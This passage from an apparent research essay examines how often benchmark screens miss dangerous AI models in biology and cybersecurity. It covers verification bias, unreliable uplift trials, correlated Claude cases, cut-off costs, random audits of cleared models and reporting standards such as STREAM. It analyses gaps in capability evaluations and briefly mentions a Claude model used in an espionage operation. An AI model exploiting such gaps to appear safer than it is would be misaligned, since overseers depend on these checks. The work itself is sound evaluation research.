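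In biology, this makes three misses among seven dangerous cases. The other four are Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Mythos Preview and the group in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. If Opus 4.6 users also did better than the internet group, which seems likely, the rate would fall to three in eight. Several other models received precautionary safeguards, and counting the high-scoring ones as dangerous would lower the rate further.

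In cybersecurity, the looser rule adds Llama 3 405B, the models in RAND's trial and the Claude model used in the espionage operation to the misses, bringing the total to four out of five. This count favors the case against the screen, because the two small trials gave no statistically significant result and the Claude model may have scored slightly above 50%.

| Rule | Biology, misses among dangerous cases | 95% range | Cyber, misses among dangerous cases | 95% range |
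|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 0 of 0 | No estimate | 0 of 0 | No estimate |
| Main | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0% to 63% | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1% to 99% |
| Looser | 3 of 7 (43%) | 10% to 82% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 28% to 99% |

The definition of a dangerous model affects the false-negative rate about as much as statistical uncertainty does. A screen has no misses under a demanding definition, but it misses nearly half of dangerous models in biology if precautionary classifications are included. Defenders and critics of a screen can therefore choose the definition that supports their view. More trials would narrow the ranges but wouldn't settle which definition to use.

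The looser rule also lets any one test clear a model, which makes the screen harder to defend. A developer who investigates a high score on any of several tests, as METR's template requires, would have caught Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 through the Virology Capabilities Test. The biology misses under this rule are therefore better evidence against relying on one test than against screening in general.

### Misses among models that nobody assesses

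The larger problem is that evaluators rarely run a costly assessment on a model with a low score. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends benchmarks as a quick first step, followed by in-depth red-teaming if the score indicates high dual-use potential, meaning the model could be used for harmful as well as legitimate purposes. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but evaluators who follow it exactly will never red-team a low-scoring model, so they will never observe a false negative, however many there are.

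In a hypothetical example, evaluators screen 100 models. They assess all 40 that the screen flags and find 12 dangerous, but they assess none of the 60 it clears. Their records will therefore show that the screen missed 0 of 12 dangerous models, however many of the cleared models are dangerous. If 5% of the cleared models are dangerous, the screen missed three, and its true false-negative rate is 3 of 15, or 20%. If 20% are dangerous, it missed 12, and the rate is 12 of 24, or 50%.

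Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical programme that screens 500 people for cancer with scans. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer.

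Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy, and five of them had cancer, which suggests about 50 cancers among all 400. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy and 50 of them had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100. On these estimates, the scan missed 50 of 117 cancers, or 43%.

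This correction is unstable when there are few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected false-negative rate would be 23%. With one cancer it would be 13%, and with none it would be zero. Cronin and Vickers object that no sound method should give such different answers because of one patient in a study of 500. They also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test in which the corrected rate was 0% but would have been 30% with a single false negative.

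Simulations by Cronin and Vickers suggest that this is normal for screening. When they simulated a study of 5,000 people with a low cut-off, and 10% of the people had the definitive test, 83% of the runs contained no false negatives. They calculate that such a study was about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had the definitive test.

The correction can't be applied to biology because it needs the share of assessed low scorers that proved dangerous, and no decidable case in the biology table had a low score. If evaluators chose those cases because of their high scores, they would have found no misses whatever the screen's true error rate. By Kaur's reasoning, a result that is equally likely under both views is not evidence for either.

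This is true of the laboratory trial, since Hong and colleagues chose its models partly for their benchmark scores. It is less clearly true of Anthropic's trials, because the company tests its leading models as they are developed, and all of them may have scored well. The upper bound of 63% therefore holds only on a favourable reading of the biology data. On an unfavourable reading, the data put no limit on the false-negative rate.

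The cyber count is better in this respect because researchers assessed three models that a 50% cut-off would have cleared, but they didn't choose them at random. The standard correction assumes that only the test score influenced who got the definitive test. Researchers often test a low-scoring AI model because it is new, popular or among the most capable, and such models are probably more dangerous than the average cleared one. Extrapolating from GPT-5 to every model below 50% on Cybench would then overstate the number of misses.

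The models also did not all get the same kind of costly assessment. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, distinguishes this problem from leaving patients unverified. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, and the researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard. In the cyber count, the three cleared models were tested with volunteers or on a live network, while the evidence on Mythos Preview came from software companies that had used it. If it is easier to impress companies than to do well on a scored test, a model above the cut-off is more likely to be counted as dangerous than an equally capable model below it, which makes the false-negative rate look lower than it is.

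### When the costly assessment is wrong

The count treats each trial result or expert judgement as correct. These are sometimes wrong, and a trial with few volunteers will often miss a real effect. SecureBio warns that readers may take a null result from such a trial to mean there is no risk, when it means the design could not detect the risk.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the clearest case. It looks like a false alarm, but it was too small to rule out a doubling of the completion rate. Hong and colleagues also counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. This is standard practice and preserves the random assignment, but it leaves fewer people in whom a benefit could show. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

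The other four false alarms rest on even smaller groups. Sonnet 4 raised scores from 25% to 42% in groups of eight to ten. If the spread of 11 to 13 points that Anthropic reports is a standard deviation, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.2 to 2.5 times, which includes a doubling. Opus 4.5, at 1.97 times, fell short of a doubling by less than any trial of this size could measure. All five are therefore better described as unproven false alarms. Luck may also have inflated Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times.

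The effect on the false-negative rate depends on whether the screen flagged or cleared the model. If all five false alarms in biology were really dangerous, the screen would have caught eight dangerous cases and missed none, and the upper bound on the false-negative rate would fall from 63% to 31%. In cybersecurity, the screen cleared both doubtful cases, Llama 3 405B and Sonnet 4. If they were really dangerous, the screen would have missed three of four dangerous models, or 75%.

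Trials that miss dangerous models bias the estimated false-negative rate only if they miss a different share below the benchmark cut-off than above it. Suppose 30 dangerous models score above the cut-off and 15 score below it. If trials detect a third of each group, they find 10 and 5, and the estimated rate is a third, the same as the true rate, though it rests on 15 cases instead of 45. But a dangerous model with a low score probably helps people less than one at the top of the range, or helps only skilled users. Trials would then miss a larger share of the dangerous models below the cut-off than above it, and the estimated rate would be too low.

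Doctors face the same difficulty when the definitive test is unreliable. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods of correcting for it. In one example, a test for precancerous cells was judged against a biopsy that finds only 74% of cases. Before correction, the test appeared to miss 35% of cases. One method lowered this estimate to 11% and the other raised it to 50%. In simulations, the first method was more accurate when the two tests' errors were independent, but both methods failed when the errors were correlated.

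Neither condition for a correction holds in AI. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models an uplift trial detects, and the errors of the automated test and the trial are probably correlated. A model that refuses many requests will score low on the test and also seem unhelpful to volunteers, so it could wrongly appear harmless in both for the same reason. A low score and a trial that found no uplift are therefore weaker combined evidence than they appear, unless the evaluators removed the refusals from both.

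*Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to require a P value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before making a new claim about the effects of AI. This makes them less likely to report uplift that isn't there, but with the same number of volunteers, a trial will miss more real uplift. For checking a screen, an estimate with its interval is more useful than knowing only whether the result was significant, because the interval shows whether a dangerous effect is still possible.

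### Models that are not independent cases

The upper-bound formula assumes independent cases, but the eight decidable cases in the biology count are related. Six are Claude models, which Anthropic trained, tested and put through its own trials. The other two are groups that included Claude models. Opus 4 appears in two of the three dangerous cases, once on its own and once as part of the group in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

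If a screen works well on one Claude model, it will probably work on the next for the same reasons, so the second success adds less evidence than the first. Statisticians sometimes express this as an effective number of cases. If every pair of cases has a correlation *r*, then *n* cases carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Nobody has measured *r* for AI models. If it were 0.5, the three dangerous cases in biology would count as 1.5 independent cases, and the upper bound would rise from 63% to about 86%.

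Adding more models from the same family would help very little. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of them would provide only as much information as two independent cases, for which the upper bound on the false-negative rate is 78%. This is a rough calculation because the formula describes averages and fits small counts of rare events poorly. Still, ten models from ten developers would provide much more evidence about a screen than ten versions of Claude.

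Misses would probably cluster for the same reason. If a developer's test set-up allows too few tokens, or its models all tend to refuse certain questions, every release may score too low. A long run of successes at one developer would not help much in predicting such a cluster at another. The cyber count has a similar overlap, since GPT-5 is both the only miss under the main rule and one of the models in RAND's trial.

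### The range that the data allow

There is no known published estimate of this false-negative rate for biology or cybersecurity, though a developer or institute may have one it hasn't released. SecureBio says the link between test scores and potential harm is poorly understood. It calls for "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood measurements researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people.

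*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly proposes using past trials to train a statistical model that forecasts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then run new trials only as spot checks and on AI models whose forecast crosses a set threshold. For biology, the predictors might combine graduate-level exams with a measure of how reliably a model follows instructions. Such a forecast would need many trials with comparable outcomes, but the largest comparable set in biology is the five Claude models in the PhD-level trials. All five are at the top of the score range, so a forecast for a low-scoring model would be an extrapolation. Dropping the spot checks to save money would also recreate verification bias.

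For a biology screen with its cut-off at the expert baseline, the published comparisons are therefore consistent with a false-negative rate from zero to 63% if we accept every favourable assumption, and they set no useful limit otherwise. For a cyber screen with a 50% cut-off, they are consistent with almost any rate between 1% and 99%. The only firm conclusion is that if GPT-5's performance on the university network counts as dangerous, a 50% cut-off on Cybench sometimes misses dangerous models.

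To show that a screen misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, researchers would need to test it on 59 independent dangerous models with no misses. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year. At that rate, reaching 59 would take 28 years, starting from three cases in biology and adding one dangerous model per trial. Testing four dangerous models separately in each trial could cut this to seven years, but each model would need enough volunteers of its own.

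The screen would be obsolete long before then. Ellison, Lee and colleagues reported in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026) that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about leading models, although a set of harder tasks still does. Each time evaluators move to harder tasks or a new cut-off, part of the old record stops applying, and the count of dangerous models caught by the current screen restarts near zero.

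## Setting a cut-off and checking it against new trials

Evaluators have to choose a cut-off now, without waiting for 59 dangerous models, and decide how many unnecessary assessments they would accept to avoid missing one dangerous model.

### Where to put the cut-off

The table below extends the first invented example, in which 10 of 100 models were dangerous and the screen sent on 30 models but missed two of the dangerous ones. Suppose the cut-off in that example was a score of 60.

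| Cut-off | Models assessed | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 60 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 50 | 50 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 40 | 85 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

If one assessment costs 1 unit and one miss costs *M* units, then:

total cost = models assessed + *M* × models missed

Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 adds 20 assessments and prevents one miss, so it is worth doing if preventing a miss is worth more than 20 assessments. Lowering it further to 40 adds another 35 assessments and prevents one more miss. If preventing a miss is worth *M* assessments, the best cut-off is 60 when *M* is 10, 50 when *M* is 30, and 40 when *M* is 100.

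The value of *M* is very uncertain. If a missed model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million. That would pay for about 53 trials at the $1.9 million the Active Site trial cost, so *M* is about 53 and the lowest cut-off in the table is best. If the added chance is one in ten thousand, *M* is about 5 and the highest cut-off is best. Nobody knows this probability to within a factor of ten, so this method can't determine the best cut-off, but evaluators who use it have to state their assumptions. The calculation also suggests that developers will tend to set the cut-off too high, because they pay for the assessments while other people would bear most of the harm from a miss.

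Preventing the last few misses can cause many more false alarms, as a screen for a different danger shows. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a program that looks for malicious "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. When set to catch 95.6% of malicious skills, it wrongly flags 2% to 4% of harmless ones. To catch 99%, it has to flag about 20% to 25% of harmless ones.

*SkillScreen* also shows that a screen needs a finely graded score. When language models judged the same skills, they gave only 13 to 60 distinct probabilities, and the first cut-off that caught 99% of the malicious skills flagged at least 87% of the harmless ones. A benchmark with few tasks also produces few distinct scores. In a single run, scores move in steps of 2.5 percentage points with 40 tasks and about 17 with six.

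The table assumes that the costly assessment recognises every dangerous model. If it recognises only half, the 20 extra assessments prevent half a miss on average, so preventing a miss must be worth the cost of 40 assessments to justify them. To make such misses less likely, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. That chance falls to about 79% if the number of volunteers stays the same but the threshold is 0.005, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers for new claims. The size of the trial also depends on which uplift is chosen as the smallest that matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold uplift as an example, and a trial sized for that could easily miss a doubling.

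### When every leading model is above the cut-off

On many biology tests, all leading models now score at or above the expert baseline, so a cut-off set there no longer clears any of them. One response is to use a harder test and a different reference point. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking a panel of specialists what score would worry them. In their made-up example, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. A panel can set the cut-off above what human experts score, so that some leading models fall below it again. But the cut-off's usefulness depends on how well the panel guesses what a score means in practice.

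Evaluators should also set the cut-off before they see the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises them to agree on thresholds while designing a test, because a threshold left undecided leads to arguments during the evaluation. With a release date approaching, it would be tempting to set the cut-off just above the model's score.

Harder tests also become saturated. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a review of sixty benchmarks found that nearly half were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

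An evaluator can also compare a new model with the last model that went through a trial. If the earlier model gave no worrying uplift and the new one scores no more than, say, 5 points higher, the evaluator relies on the earlier trial instead of running another. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect when developers judge models only against other models. If developers compare each release only with the one before, and each scores 4 points higher, ten releases add 40 points without a new trial. Comparing each release with the last model that had a trial avoids this, because the second release is already 8 points above that model and triggers a new trial.

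Developers can also assume every leading model is dangerous, apply strong safeguards to all of them, and use trials to decide whether to relax the safeguards. A dangerous model that the benchmarks miss would then do less harm, though the safeguards will block some legitimate scientific questions. METR's post recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since the programs that now filter dangerous biology requests probably took months to develop. For frontier developers, applying safeguards by default and comparing each new model with the last one tested seems more workable than looking for a new fixed cut-off every few months. Developers whose models are well behind can still use a fixed cut-off to avoid some assessments.

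### Predicting uplift with a formula

A cut-off reduces a model's scores to one decision. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using them to predict the size of the uplift instead, with a regression fitted to past trials:

uplift ≈ β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + … + βₙ × benchmarkₙ

Uplift here is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. The regression estimates each weight β from models that have both benchmark scores and a trial result. For cybersecurity, the benchmarks might be a general programming test and a test of writing exploits.

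In an invented biology example, predicted uplift is 1 + 0.01 × virology score + 0.005 × protocol score. The formula starts at 1 because a useless model should leave people's performance unchanged. A model that scores 60 on virology and 80 on protocols has a predicted uplift of 2.0, and one that scores 40 and 60 has a predicted uplift of 1.7. If evaluators set the cut-off for trials at 1.8, the first model gets a trial, and the second gets one only if it is chosen for a spot check.

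The proposal gives a result within the few days before a release, and it would reward people for building benchmarks that predict uplift. It would mainly be useful for minor new versions of a model, where a full trial is hard to justify.

There is too little data to fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine public trials of harmful tasks, and four of them have no uplift figure. Some models also have several figures, such as 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7. A formula that uses only benchmark scores gives the same prediction for a model in every trial, so each kind of trial would need its own version. For the PhD-level virology trials, that leaves three uplift ratios. A formula with a constant and two benchmarks has three numbers to estimate, so it would almost always fit three ratios perfectly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do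 with virology.

When people without a model score zero, dividing by their performance doesn't give a finite number. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats the result as infinite uplift and as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. The warning is sensible, but a regression can't use an infinite value, and leaving those cases out would remove the most alarming results from the data. Predicting the percentage-point difference between people with and without the model would avoid this problem.

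Even with more trials, it would be hard to tell which benchmarks deserve the most weight, because scores on different benchmarks rise together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. But *One Capability or Many?* cites an analysis that found eight factors in 60 models' scores on a wider collection of 44 benchmarks.

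When scores on two benchmarks are correlated, very different formulas can fit past results equally well. Suppose every model so far has scored the same in virology as in mathematics. The formulas 1 + 0.02 × virology and 1 + 0.02 × mathematics then make identical predictions for those models. If a developer removes hazardous biology from the training data and the next model scores 30 in virology and 80 in mathematics, the first formula predicts an uplift of 1.6 and the second 2.6. A fitted formula is least reliable for a model whose scores break the earlier pattern, which is also where a benchmark specific to biology should be most useful.

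A fair test would be whether biology benchmarks predict uplift better than general ones do. *One Capability or Many?* describes a similar comparison for office work, which used ten models to check whether occupation-specific tests predicted performance on realistic job tasks better than generic tests. The occupation-specific tests predicted performance at least as well in most comparisons. Nobody has enough uplift trials to do the same for biology or hacking.

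New models also tend to score outside the range of the old data. A regression fitted to scores between 20 and 60 has no data near 85, and the true relationship may not be a straight line. A line fitted to results from the UK institute's 32-step cyber range before any model had finished it would have predicted no complete attacks. Underestimates at the top of the range are more serious than overestimates, because they could lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model rather than just run an unnecessary trial.

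For now, the formula is better suited to predicting trial results than to clearing models. Evaluators could publish a predicted uplift, with an interval, before each trial and track how often the result falls inside the interval. After several trials, they would know how large the errors are and how much margin to build into a threshold.

### Random audits of cleared models

If evaluators run expert red-teaming or uplift trials only on models with high benchmark scores, they cannot find the dangerous models that a formula or cut-off misses. They can correct this verification bias by also testing a random sample of low-scoring models the same way.

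In the invented case of 40 flagged and 60 cleared models, the assessments found 12 dangerous models among the 40. Suppose evaluators draw 10 of the 60 at random and all 10 prove safe. If *D* of the 60 are dangerous, the chance of drawing none of them is:

(60 − *D*)/60 × (59 − *D*)/59 × … × (51 − *D*)/51

This chance is 5.4% with 14 dangerous models and 4.2% with 15, so at 95% confidence the evaluators can rule out 15 or more but not 14. The screen might therefore have missed 14 of 26 dangerous models, a false-negative rate of 54%.

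| Cleared models audited, all safe | Most dangerous models that may remain | Highest false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 54% |
| 20 | 6 | 33% |
| 30 | 4 | 25% |
| 40 | 2 | 14% |
| 50 | 1 | 8% |

Evaluators would have to audit 58 of the 60 to rule out even one miss, so the screen would save them almost no work. Finding no misses is therefore weak reassurance unless the audit is large.

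A small audit is better at exposing a bad screen. If 6 of the 60 cleared models were dangerous, an audit of 10 would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one. Evaluators would learn more from one confirmed miss than from many correct flags, because they could look for its cause and retest other models with the same weakness.

These figures also assume that the assessment detects every dangerous model it tests. If it detects only half of them, there could still be up to about 30 dangerous models, instead of 14, after an audit of 10 models finds none.

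Evaluators can learn more from the same number of assessments by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where misses are probably more common. They might assess half of the models in that band and a tenth of the rest, then count each miss in the band as two and each miss elsewhere as ten. The estimated total is still unbiased if they choose models at random within each group, but it can vary a lot from sample to sample because a single miss far below the cut-off adds ten.

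Evaluators may be able to add low-scoring models, each with its own volunteers, to the trials they already run on leading models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that every trial also have the model do the task alone. If people with the model do better than both the model alone and people without it, a benchmark that tests models alone is likely to understate the danger, and low-scoring models deserve a closer look.

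### How often to repeat the trials

METR's post proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, and more often later, to validate the automated tests that developers run on every model in between. It also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, in which new volunteers would keep joining and use new models as they came out. The proposal is the personal view of its author, who helped run the Active Site trial.

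If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK institute estimated in February 2026, it grows about 2.4-fold in the six months between trials. A fixed schedule should therefore include triggers for an earlier check, such as a large jump in scores or a new scaffold that makes existing models much more capable.

The proposal applies only where developers can meaningfully reverse a release. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected from its scores, the developer can tighten its safeguards, and the author considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The author says the argument fails if developers can't reverse the release, if the stakes are too high or if the next trial is too far away. Even with a closed model, a developer can't undo help the model has already given, and it can tighten safeguards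 quickly only if it has built them in advance.

Developers can't reverse an open-weight release if a later trial finds the model dangerous, and outsiders can keep improving the model. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers of open models to predict how performance might improve over the next 12 to 24 months, compared with 3 to 6 months for other models. An evaluator who uses the same cut-off for both kinds of release therefore accepts more risk from open models. A stricter rule would require a trial before release, or a cut-off low enough to allow for a year or two of improvements by outsiders.

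Regular trials of closed models could still help. If open models reach the same level on cyber tasks four to seven months later, a trial of the closed model may finish before a comparable open model is ready. A worrying result would be a strong reason to delay releasing the open model, but a reassuring result would be weaker evidence that the open model is safe, because people can retrain it in ways the trial didn't test.

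Evaluators should also set rules for changing the cut-off after a new trial. If the trial finds that a model the screen cleared is dangerous, they should lower the cut-off below that model's score and reassess the models between the old and new cut-offs. Raising the cut-off after a trial finds nothing is riskier. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test, in which evaluators can claim safety only if the likely range of the effect stays within limits set in advance. In the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the change in the completion rate ended at a gain of 6.9 percentage points, which would meet a limit of 10 points, but the interval for the ratio ended at 2.62, which would exceed a limit of 2. Evaluators should therefore choose both the measure and the limit before they see the data.

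Whoever sets a cut-off should also be slow to raise it because of one trial. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them with new data, and that the effects found in those new tests are typically less than half the original size.

### What a report must state

Outsiders can judge a screen only if they know whether the developer chose the cut-off before seeing the score. Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should disclose this and state which results would have changed their conclusion. In one of the standard's invented examples, the developer tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would only mean that more testing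 was needed. Under the standard, developers should also report how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether any of them seriously disagreed.

STREAM also calls for the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. These matter most when a score is near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 50%, a model that scores 47%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 52%, is not clearly below it. A cautious evaluator would clear a model only if the whole interval is below the cut-off.

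For trials, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers register their plan, keep the model version fixed, check whether the control group secretly used AI, share data on individual participants, and disclose support from AI companies, including free access to models. Its template for stating a result includes the people, the task, the comparison, the effect with its interval, and the period. For the Active Site trial, the statement might read: "Among novices attempting three laboratory tasks over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate by about −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with the internet alone." This wording makes it much harder to mistake the result for a finding about experts or later models.

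Some of these details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues would let developers give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which would then confirm in the public report that it has seen them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* similarly proposes that the national institutes keep a secure register of trial plans.

A developer can satisfy all 28 STREAM criteria with a poor test, because the criteria cover only the quality of the reporting. Nobody has yet checked whether following the 33 guidelines for trials in *Principles and Guidelines* leads to better research. The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary advice on trials, while *Principles and Guidelines* leaves out evaluations that use only benchmarks. Neither standard explains how to report the comparison between benchmark and trial results, which outsiders need to check a screen.

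Checking the cut-off against new trials requires a public list of every model that took the automated test, including those the screen cleared. Each entry should give the model's version and score, the cut-off in force at the time, and whether evaluators assessed the model further. If they did, the entry should also state how they chose the model, the result with its uncertainty interval, and whether they tested the same version. Most cleared models would need only one line ending in "not assessed".
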